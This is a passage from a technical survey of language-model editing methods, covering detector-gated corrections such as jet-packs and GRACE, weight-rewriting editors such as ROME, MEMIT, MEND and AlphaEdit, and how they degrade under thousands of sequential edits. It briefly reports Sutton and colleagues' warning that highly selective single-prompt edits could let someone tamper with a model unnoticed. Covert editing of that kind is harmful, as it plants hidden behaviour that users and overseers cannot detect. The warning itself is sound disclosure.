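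How far a radius reaches depends on how distance is measured. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) runs GRACE with cosine distance and a starting radius of 1.0. If cosine distance has its usual meaning, one minus the cosine of the angle, that radius covers every direction less than 90° from the key, or half of all directions. On a unit sphere, a Euclidean radius of 1.0 would reach only 60° from the key.

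### Detector neurons in existing layers

Sutton and colleagues used this equivalence to build a detector without training it. As in the one-step correctors for image classifiers, the normalised feature vector of the problematic prompt supplies the weights. The detector fires on **z** when

⟨**z**, **k**⟩ ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is a small tolerance. Their experiments used θ = 0.005, which gives the cap of about 5.7°. The neuron also multiplies the margin by a large number. For nearly all other prompts the result is so far below zero that even a smooth activation function outputs practically nothing, which avoids the small leak in Transformer-Patcher.

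An in-place edit writes this detector over an existing neuron, chosen because its incoming weights are small. Gradient descent then finds outgoing weights that make the model produce the desired answer. The model keeps its size and structure.

Sutton and colleagues tested 1,000 such edits from each of two datasets, one edit at a time, on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. The method works on Mamba, which is not a transformer, because its blocks have a similar enough form. They counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as an error, whether or not it was false. One edit changed Mamba's completion of "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" from "Armenian" to "French". They counted an edit as successful if the first token was right and the wanted answer appeared somewhere in the generated text, so text from a successful edit could still contain mistakes.

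To look for side effects, they had the original model continue other prompts, then measured how much an edit raised the perplexity of these texts. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. In-place edits raised it by 0.07% in Llama and 0.08% in GPT-J. ROME, an editor that changes existing weights and has no detector, raised it by 3.6% in Llama and 6.8% in GPT-J.

Most of the small disturbance in later layers came from deleting the old neuron. In GPT-J, for example, accuracy on a short version of a science quiz fell from 48.90% to 48.44% after each of three edits, and it fell by the same amount when the researchers set the old neuron's weights to zero without inserting an edit.

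### Jet-pack blocks

To hold many corrections without overwriting anything, Sutton and colleagues add a separate block, which they call a jet-pack. It takes a feature vector **x** from one of the model's layers and computes

J(**x**) = **x** + W₂ ReLU(W₁ρ(**x**) + **b**), where ρ(**x**) = (**x** − **m**)/‖**x** − **m**‖.

Each row of W₁ contains the detector weights for one correction, and the matching column of W₂ contains what that correction adds. If no detector fires, the ReLU units output zero and **x** passes through unchanged. The owner can remove a correction by deleting its row and column, and can compare keys to find corrections that would trigger each other.

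The vector **m** is the average feature vector of a sample of ordinary text. When feature vectors are clustered well away from the origin, normalising them without first subtracting **m** puts them in a small patch of the sphere, where the detectors are close together. Subtracting **m** first spreads them around the whole sphere. In GPT-J's layer 18, the intrinsic dimension (the measure of separability defined earlier) was 16.7 for the jet-pack's vectors and 13.9 for those that GRACE would use.

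Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 corrections into a jet-pack for each of the three models. At least 99.8% of them worked with all the others present. The researchers had already left out prompts for which gradient descent found no working correction, so this figure measures how much the corrections interfere with each other.

### How often a detector fires by mistake

A theorem by Sutton and colleagues limits the chance that a detector fires on a random prompt:

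P ≤ 2^(−½(1 + n)).

Here n is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' normalised feature vectors at the threshold δ = 2θ(θ − 2), which is about −0.02 for θ = 0.005.

The proof starts with two prompts drawn independently. If each has probability P of activating the detector, both do with probability P². When both do, their feature vectors lie in the same small cap, so they are no further apart than two points on opposite edges of it. For vectors **x** and **y** at that greatest distance, ⟨**x** − **y**, **y**⟩ = 2(1 − θ)² − 2, which equals δ. Any two vectors in the cap therefore satisfy ⟨**x** − **y**, **y**⟩ ≥ δ. Two random prompts satisfy this condition with probability 2^(−(1 + n)), by the definition of intrinsic dimension. So P² is at most 2^(−(1 + n)), and taking the square root gives the bound.

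With n = 20, the bound is 2^(−10.5), or about 690 false activations per million prompts. Reducing it tenfold takes about 6.6 more dimensions. For GPT-J, the jet-pack's 16.7 dimensions give a bound of about 2,200 per million, compared with 5,700 for GRACE's 13.9. In practice, Sutton and colleagues found similar rates of false activation for both methods.

The bound is pessimistic because it covers every possible key, including one in the most crowded part of the sphere. If the key is drawn at random from the same distribution as the prompts, the definition of intrinsic dimension gives an average false activation probability of at most 2^(−(1 + n)), without the factor of one half in the exponent. For n = 20, that is less than one false activation in two million prompts.

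The next table compares the bound with the rates that Sutton and colleagues measured for the 10,000-correction jet-packs. All rates are per million prompts. The corrections came from a collection of short factual statements, and "similar prompts" are 10,877 other statements from it. The bound applies to a single detector, while the measured rate counts a prompt if any of the 10,000 detectors fired on it.

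| Model and layer | Bound, Wikipedia text | Measured, Wikipedia text | Bound, similar prompts | Measured, similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 700 | 0 | 1,800 | 800 |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 2,200 | 0 | 2,700 | 200 |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 500 | 0 | 4,800 | 600 |

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the jet-pack as a whole, because adding Llama's bound of 1,800 false activations per million prompts over 10,000 detectors gives a limit of 18 expected activations per prompt. The average-case calculation for Llama gives about 3.2 false activations per million prompts for each detector, so at most 3.2% of similar prompts would activate at least one of the 10,000 detectors. The measured share was 0.08%, or about nine of the 10,877 prompts.

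The table also shows that the bound depends on which prompts people send. For Mamba, it is almost ten times as high for similar prompts as for Wikipedia text. An owner who estimates n from general text could therefore underestimate the bound for a system whose users all ask about the same subject.

### Which layer to edit

The layer makes a large difference. In all three models, single detectors in the middle and later layers responded to almost no other prompts from the datasets. In Mamba's early layers, where the intrinsic dimension is low, many more jet-pack corrections triggered one another. Raising the tolerance θ from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the bound to roughly 10% or more in most layers of most models.

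Sutton and colleagues also checked 1,000 detectors on text from varied sources. They found no false activations in Llama's layer 21 or GPT-J's layer 18, and an average rate of about 155 per million in Mamba's layer 33.

They recommend a layer about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension is highest. Huang and colleagues prefer the last layer. In their six-layer decoder, neurons added to the first two layers could not correct the model, and moving the added neurons from the third layer to the last raised generality from 74% to 81%. Hartvigsen and colleagues got their best results from interior layers, since GRACE's corrections in the last layer they tried did not carry over to rephrasings. These editors use different detectors and balance generality and locality differently, so a layer that suits one may be a poor choice for another.

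### Correcting a single prompt

Sutton and colleagues deliberately aim each edit at one prompt. They argue that a correction meant to cover related questions also risks changing answers that were right, and they attribute GRACE's loss of performance on its original test data to this generality. They therefore did not measure whether their own corrections work for rephrasings. They warn that the same selectivity could help someone tamper with a model unnoticed.

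A small tolerance may be enough if a program sends a model the same request each day and its owner only needs that exact request corrected. A public chatbot gets the same question in many wordings, and someone would have to find and correct each wording that falls outside the cap. A larger tolerance would cover more wordings, but the bound is already around 10% at θ = 0.05, so the theorem would then offer little protection to unrelated prompts.

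## What happens when an edit rewrites existing weights instead?

An edit that rewrites existing weights has no detector to switch it off, so the editor must find a change that has a large effect on the input being corrected but little effect on other inputs. The advantages are that the model runs as fast as before and nobody has to maintain a list of corrections.

### A matrix as a memory

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. Such a layer has two matrices. The first, followed by the activation function, turns the incoming feature vector into a list of activations, one for each hidden unit. The second, W, turns that list into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key **k**, and the output W**k** as the value stored under it. (Geva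 and colleagues used "key" differently, for the weights of a single unit.) The key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value contains what the model has learned about it.

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, records the activations at the name's last token, and averages them. The average is the key **k**∗.
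2. It uses gradient descent to find a value **v**∗ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. It changes W so that **k**∗ returns **v**∗.

The third step has an exact formula. Suppose training left W as the best least-squares fit to a large set of keys and values, stored as the columns of K and V. The edited matrix W + ΔW must return **v**∗ for **k**∗ and should otherwise fit the old pairs as closely as possible. Because W is already the best fit, any change ΔW adds exactly ‖ΔW K‖² to the total squared error. Minimising this amount under the condition ΔW**k**∗ = **v**∗ − W**k**∗, with Lagrange's method, gives ΔW = **a**(C⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and **a** is some vector. The condition then determines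 **a**, and the result is

ΔW = (**v**∗ − W**k**∗)(C⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ / (**k**∗ᵀC⁻¹**k**∗).

The first bracket is the gap between the wanted value and the old one. C measures how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction. Nobody knows the full set K, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that the output for **k**∗ changes by exactly this gap. The update is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name.

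For any other input, with key **k**, the layer's output changes by

ΔW**k** = s(**k**)(**v**∗ − W**k**∗), where s(**k**) = **k**∗ᵀC⁻¹**k** / (**k**∗ᵀC⁻¹**k**∗).

So every input receives the same vector, multiplied by its own share s. The share is a weighted sum of the entries in the input's key. The weights, C⁻¹**k**∗, are those of Fisher's discriminant, except that ROME doesn't subtract the mean. A corrector for an image classifier acts only when such a sum reaches a threshold, whereas ROME has no threshold and multiplies the change by the sum.

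### Why the change reaches other inputs

Suppose C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1. The share s is then the cosine of the angle between **k** and **k**∗. An unrelated input whose key has cosine 0.6 with **k**∗ receives 60% of the change, and one with cosine −0.6 receives 60% of it in the opposite direction. An input receives none of the change only if its key is at exact right angles to **k**∗, which is rare. With ReLU units, for example, no activation is negative, so two keys are at right angles only if no unit is active in both.

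Using the real C instead of the identity reduces the damage by steering the change away from directions that are common in the keys of ordinary text. Take **k**∗ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose ordinary keys have length 1 and lie mostly along the first axis. Their two entries are uncorrelated, with average squares of 0.9 and 0.1. An input with the key (1, 0) would receive 60% of the change with the identity, but receives only 10% with the real C. For an unusual input with the key (0, 1), the share rises from 80% to 118%. Over all ordinary keys, the root-mean-square share falls from 62% to 38%.

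The share is usually much smaller in a real model because keys have thousands of entries. If C is averaged over ordinary keys, the mean squared share is 1/(**k**∗ᵀC⁻¹**k**∗), and the average value of **k**ᵀC⁻¹**k** over those keys equals the number of entries. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, has 6,400 entries in each key. If the edited subject's key has this average value, the root-mean-square share is 1/80, or about 1.3%. Such small shares help explain why an edit with no detector can look local. Inputs that resemble the corrected one, such as questions about other landmarks, can still receive a much larger share.

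Sutton and colleagues object that rewriting existing weights alters the internal representation of every input, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee such an edit will not degrade the model. But a small internal change often leaves the model's most probable next token the same, so the answer may not change.

### What ROME guarantees

ROME guarantees that the edited matrix returns **v**∗ when its input is exactly **k**∗. But **k**∗ is an average, and the activations in a real prompt differ slightly from it, so the guarantee does not strictly cover even the corrected question. For other inputs, ROME keeps the total squared disturbance to the sampled keys as small as the edit allows, but it does not limit the disturbance to any single input.

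Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. They used false statements so that a model would be unlikely to prefer the new answer before the edit. They also asked about neighbours, similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. The table gives their results, in per cent, for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Prefers new answer | Prefers it when rephrased | Prefers true answer for neighbours |
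|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

On GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, ROME reached 99.1% on rephrasings, and the score for neighbours fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. No other editor in the 2022 comparison did well on both measures.

These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass without giving the new answer. Generated text shows more of an edit's effects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, just as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as more consistent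 with the new fact as they were to choose text from the restricted fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. It no longer requires each new key to return exactly the wanted value. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same two aims, but MEMIT treats an error on a new fact as a cost to weigh against errors on old ones. Within one layer, the best compromise is

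ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the new facts' keys, and the columns of R are the differences between their target and old values. C₀ is the average of **kk**ᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count.

For a single fact, this formula gives ROME's change multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = **k**∗ᵀC₀⁻¹**k**∗. If q is 4, the change at the corrected key is 80% of what was wanted, and the change at every other input is also 80% of ROME's. A larger λ makes q smaller, so it protects other inputs by weakening the correction.

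MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first computes a target for the internal vector at layer 8. It then edits layer 3, and this edit is meant to supply a sixth of the necessary change. MEMIT recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues upwards to layer 8, where the edit is meant to supply the whole remainder. Later layers can therefore make up for some of the shortfall in earlier ones.

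MEMIT does not guarantee an exact output for any input, new or old. With only a few edits, ROME's corrections held up better under rephrasing, while MEMIT disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less. Meng and colleagues attribute ROME's advantage to its exact constraint. They designed MEMIT for large batches. After one batch of 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 98.9% of the edited facts, but its score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

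### MEND: learning to reshape a gradient

An older method starts from fine-tuning. For a layer with input **u**, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is **δu**ᵀ for each token, where **δ** is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Each token's contribution to a fine-tuning step therefore also has rank one, and it changes the layer's output for another input **z** in proportion to ⟨**u**, **z**⟩. Like ROME with C set to the identity, it changes the output for every input not orthogonal to **u**.

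In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) train small networks to turn **u** and **δ** into better vectors before changing the weights. Their method, MEND, works with the two vectors because the full gradient is too large. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, while the two vectors have 20,000 in total.

Each training step uses one sample edit, one rephrasing of it and one randomly chosen unrelated input. The loss is

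L = 0.1 L_edit + L_loc.

L_edit is small when the edited model gives the wanted answer to the rephrasing. L_loc measures how far the edited model's predictions for the unrelated input have moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After training, MEND needs only a mistake and its correction to make an edit.

MEND thus learns locality from examples, and locality isn't guaranteed for any input. The original results for single edits were good for 2021. On GPT-J, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time, averaged over the edited texts and shortened versions of them, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. MEND raised perplexity on other text by 0.031, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.125. On T5-XXL, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights, MEND succeeded 89% of the time and fine-tuning 87%, and neither lowered accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

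However, random unrelated inputs are an easy test. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small model's answer about the president of Mexico, it began to name the same man as vice-president, though its earlier answer to that question was also wrong. In the CounterFact comparison on GPT-2 XL, MEND lowered the score for neighbours from 78.1% to 37.9%. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact handled 97.0% of rephrasings but lowered the neighbour score to 5.5%. MEND probably fails here because its training loss includes unrelated inputs but no deliberately chosen neighbours.

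### AlphaEdit: protecting a sample of keys

ROME and MEMIT try to keep the disturbance to ordinary keys small. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add to the MEMIT procedure, tries to make it zero for a chosen sample. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀, then look for directions in which none of these keys has any component. Such directions are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. If they form the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ removes everything else from a vector, so PK₀ = 0. Replacing ΔW with ΔWP gives

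(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer's output therefore stays the same for every sampled key and for any weighted sum of sampled keys, so the guarantee covers many inputs outside the sample.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose every sampled key lies along the first axis. The smallest weight change that the projection permits and that still corrects **k**∗ = (0.6, 0.8) does not affect an input with the key (1, 0). An input with the key (0, 1) receives 125% of the correction made at **k**∗, compared with 118% under ROME. The projection protects the sample by confining the edit to directions that the sample does not use, but an unusual input may depend on those directions.

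The method also works only if such directions exist. If **k**∗ were a weighted sum of sampled keys, P would reduce it to zero and no edit would be possible. With 100,000 keys and far fewer dimensions, the sampled keys could easily have at least a small component in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. This makes edits possible but the guarantee only approximate, because the sampled keys can have small components in the directions that the edit uses. Facts that the editor inserted earlier are not in K₀, and only a penalty term protects them.

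Fang and colleagues published results only for sequences of edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the facts and 94.2% of rephrasings. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the protection for sampled keys did not extend to many of them. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% on the same three measures. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same AlphaEdit scores with the published code.

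Suresh and Hariharan also tried models that the original work had not covered. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded and the score for neighbours fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, 45.3% of edits succeeded, and the score for neighbours fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. They suspect the cause is a step in Gemma-2 that normalises each feed-forward layer's output, which would give the planned change the wrong size. That could explain the failed edits but not, by itself, the damage to protected facts, because an output that has not changed stays the same after normalisation.

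### Does causal tracing find the best layer to edit?

Someone has to choose the layer that ROME edits, and the original method for choosing it was causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which sharply lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third keeps the same noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information about the answer.

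In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject. They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token, and its edits carried over to rephrasings best around layer 18. They took these results as confirmation of their conclusion.

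That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a particular fact identifies a good layer for editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts appeared to be outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

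The first of those percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably reflects its failure there, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editors and other measures of success, including rephrasings and neighbours. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt like the one used in tracing. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

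Hase and colleagues suggest that because each layer adds to a running total, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some do. This is close to a conjecture in the ROME paper that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can correctly locate a fact in a model without helping to choose where to change it. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the subject's last token as the place to edit.

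Later work mostly supports them on individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three wordings of a prompt linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris and got layers 16, 12 and 20, so an editor relying on tracing would have to choose among three layers for one fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further experiments in which knowing which layer was edited predicted success better than the tracing results did, and it proposes using gradients to choose layers instead.

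Tracing is better at finding layers where edits work well on average. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at layers with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the success of edits correlated strongly with the tracing effect in one such model, LLaDA (0.98), but much less in another, Dream (0.33). Edits to Dream still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, since a method can find a generally good range of layers without finding the best layer for each fact.

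The choice of layers may also matter less than the dispute suggests. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers by less than half a percentage point on reliability, generality and locality, though the gap was about four points on a further measure of generality. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose the layers for each edit. In long sequences of edits, this improved on a similar editor by 8.48% on average while changing half as many layers per edit. The gain doesn't prove that the chosen layers store the facts, because changing fewer weights could itself reduce the damage.

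Some knowledge may have no single best layer to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15. The proposed editor therefore changes the two groups of layers separately. For simple facts, the most direct approach is to try edits at many layers and token positions and measure which ones work, as the work on masked diffusion models did.

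## What happens when thousands of corrections pile up?

The owner of a system in use has to keep correcting it as it makes new mistakes, which researchers call sequential editing. An editing method that works well for one correction can fail after a few hundred. New corrections can undo old ones, change unrelated answers, or damage unrelated abilities. With Transformer-Patcher, 97% of corrections still worked after 2,308 edits to a small model, but a widely used system might need hundreds of thousands of edits.

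### False activations add up

Suppose a model has 10,000 gated edits, and each detector fires wrongly on one input in 100,000. If the detectors err independently, the share of inputs that trigger at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

At the same error rate, 1,000 edits would affect about 1% of inputs and 100,000 edits about 63%. With 10,000 edits, the total stays near 1% only if each detector fires wrongly on no more than about one in a million inputs.

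If several detectors tend to fire on the same inputs, fewer inputs are affected, but each receives several wrong corrections. Very narrow detectors can meet the stricter target. In the jet-pack experiment on Llama 3 8B, 10,000 detectors together fired on only 0.08% of similar prompts. But Sutton and colleagues built each detector to fire on a single prompt, and widening them to cover rephrasings would raise the rate.

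Corrected inputs are also more likely to resemble one another than to resemble ordinary text, so the detector for one correction can fire on an input meant for another. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier editors. After the model was corrected to give 2006 as the year an athletics competition began, it also answered "2006" when asked for the release date of the fifth season of "Ruby".

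### Small disturbances accumulate

Each ROME edit to GPT-2 XL typically disturbs other inputs by about 1/80 of the change made at the corrected input. If these disturbances are similar in size and unrelated in direction, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. The total would then reach about 40% of one correction after 1,000 edits and 125% after 10,000. If the disturbances all point the same way, the total would reach 100% after 80 edits.

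New edits damage earlier corrections as well as the model's original knowledge. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this by editing CounterFact statements into GPT-J one at a time. With ROME, the model forgot earlier edits slowly at first, and its scores on four language tasks drifted down. Then, at some point between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, a single edit made the model forget nearly everything it had been taught and fail the language tasks, and new edits stopped working. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many facts and lasted until roughly 1,400 edits.

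Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar decline on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and dialogue. They edited GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with four methods. One method, which alters individual neurons linked to a fact, reduced scores to nearly zero after a single edit. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the weights they change, and sets the rest to zero. It reduced the damage while keeping over 94% of the editing performance.

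### A coding error and growing weights

Gupta and colleagues had noticed that the edits behind ROME's sudden collapses changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal edits, and crippled the model even when they were the first edits made. In a follow-up, *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced the collapses to an avoidable problem in the published code. ROME's formula uses the averaged key **k**∗ throughout, but the code used the key of the plain prompt in some places. The denominator **k**∗ᵀC⁻¹**k**∗ is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update enormous.

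Using the averaged key everywhere removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 97.9% of edited facts with the corrected code, compared with 62.4% with the original code. The gradual decline remained, with the score for neighbouring facts at 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when the researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

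*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that consistent keys kept the model stable, but edits to the facts that had caused collapses often failed on the plain prompt, whose key differs greatly from the average. Adding random text before the question made all of these edits work, but they worked on only 17% of rephrasings in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, studied the gradual decline in longer streams of edits. They made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and tracked the norm of each edited matrix, a measure of its size. The norm grew to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT and to about twice under AlphaEdit. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so a layer with larger weights can dominate the total. This helps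 the edits succeed but suppresses information that other tasks need.

They also found that editing makes the model too confident in the edited facts. The unedited model assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it knew, while edited facts reached 0.75 to 0.99. When they stopped the search for a new value as soon as the wanted answer became the most probable one, AlphaEdit's success after 10,000 edits rose from 72.7% to 88.4%, and its success on rephrasings rose from 63.4% to 82.1%. Their full method, ENCORE, also penalizes growth of the matrix, and it maintained the model's performance on six general tasks through all 10,000 edits.

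Those general tasks are a poor test of whether a model keeps individual facts. With early stopping, AlphaEdit scored only 56.5% on neighbouring facts, compared with 89.5% for unedited Llama 3 8B in the original AlphaEdit experiments. A model can therefore keep its ability to classify sentences while many of its unedited facts change.

### Side memories

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and puts all the edits in a copy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy the second matrix of one late feed-forward layer and edit only the copy, which they call a side memory. For each question, a router measures how far apart the outputs of the two matrices are:

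score = ‖**a**(W′ − W)‖,

where **a** is the layer's list of activations, W is the original matrix and W′ is the copy. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy. Training raises the score for corrected questions and lowers it for unrelated ones.

Edits could still overwrite each other inside the copy. WISE therefore splits them into groups, restricts each group to a random subset of the weights, and then merges the results. If each subset contains 20% of the weights, any two subsets share about 4% of all the weights.

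Wang and colleagues compared the editors on Llama 2 7B with questions from zsRE. All figures are in per cent.

| Editor | Edited questions after 1 edit | Edited questions after 1,000 | Rephrasings after 1,000 | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT, in sequence | 84 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| MEMIT, in one batch | 84 | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| GRACE | 99 | 93 | 8 | 100 |
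| WISE | 98 | 77 | 72 | 100 |

The two MEMIT rows show how much harm comes from applying corrections one after another, since a single batch lets the formula balance all the new facts against each other. WISE offers the best compromise in the table, but it had already lost about a fifth of its reliability. Its router's threshold is the lowest score of any correction so far, so it can never rise, and one weakly recognised correction can make the router send many unrelated questions to the copy.

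REPAIR adds regular testing to this design. It keeps several side memories, tests the corrections in each, deletes the memory with the highest error rate, and trains a replacement on the corrections that failed. It also groups similar corrections before training and gives more weight in the merge to the groups it has learned well. Wang, Wang and colleagues report 10% to 30% higher editing accuracy than earlier methods and much less forgetting. They tested four models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 1,000 edits, which is still a short stream. The repeated testing also requires the owner to keep every correction and its right answer.

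### Updates that interfere less

Other researchers still change the model's own weights but try to stop successive updates from adding up. HiEdit uses one network to choose which layers to edit and a second to compute the changes. Wang and colleagues reward the first network according to how much better editing the chosen layers works than editing all of them. On Llama 3 8B, they found that existing editors began to lose both general and previously edited knowledge after about 5,000 of 20,000 zsRE edits. RLEdit, the editor that HiEdit improved on, already trains on whole sequences of edits and includes recent edits in its loss.

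RLEdit owes much of its stability to a step that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call lifelong normalisation. Many editors build an update from a gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. Gradients from different edits tend to share a common component, and an editor that keeps it pushes the model the same way every time. Lifelong normalisation keeps a running mean *m* and standard deviation *σ* over all edits so far, and replaces each entry *z* of the vectors that define an edit with

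(z − m)/σ.

Subtracting the mean removes the shared push, and dividing by *σ* stops a few large entries from dominating. The editor then solves a least-squares problem that penalizes large weight changes.

Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the updates stay bounded and those for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular on average. One assumption is that the gradients' mean and spread drift less and less as editing continues. Nobody can observe the true mean and spread, but the running estimates settled in their experiments. The theory also explains why, surprisingly, later edits worked better when the editor had already made thousands of others. By then it had better estimates of the mean and spread.

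Their own editor, StableEdit, starts with some practice edits to get good estimates and whitens the gradients fully instead of rescaling each entry separately. After 20,000 zsRE edits with StableEdit, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 90.6% of the edited questions and 88.4% of the rephrasings correctly, compared with 86.1% and 81.2% with AlphaEdit. On Mistral 7B, StableEdit reached 87.4% and 82.9%, while AlphaEdit scored zero. StableEdit also kept scores on five general language tasks close to the original model's through 30,000 edits.

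Without normalisation, StableEdit's edits had practically no effect on Mistral in Ma and colleagues' test. The scores fell to almost exactly those of the unedited model (39.13% against 39.14% on edited questions). Ma and colleagues described this as a collapse, but the model itself was not damaged. Normalisation in this editor makes the updates large enough to work, as well as keeping them from interfering.

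Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, introduced GLIME, which combines three safeguards. Each edit also trains the model on a few earlier corrections, so that it does not forget them. It trains the model on pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, using the loss

L_pref = −log σ(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)),

where σ is now the logistic function, *y⁺* is the better response and *y⁻* the worse one. This loss is small when the model prefers the better response, so it discourages edits that spoil the model's general writing. Finally, GLIME removes from each update any component along stored directions that earlier edits used. It stores 256 directions, so after thousands of edits it cannot reserve a separate one for each.

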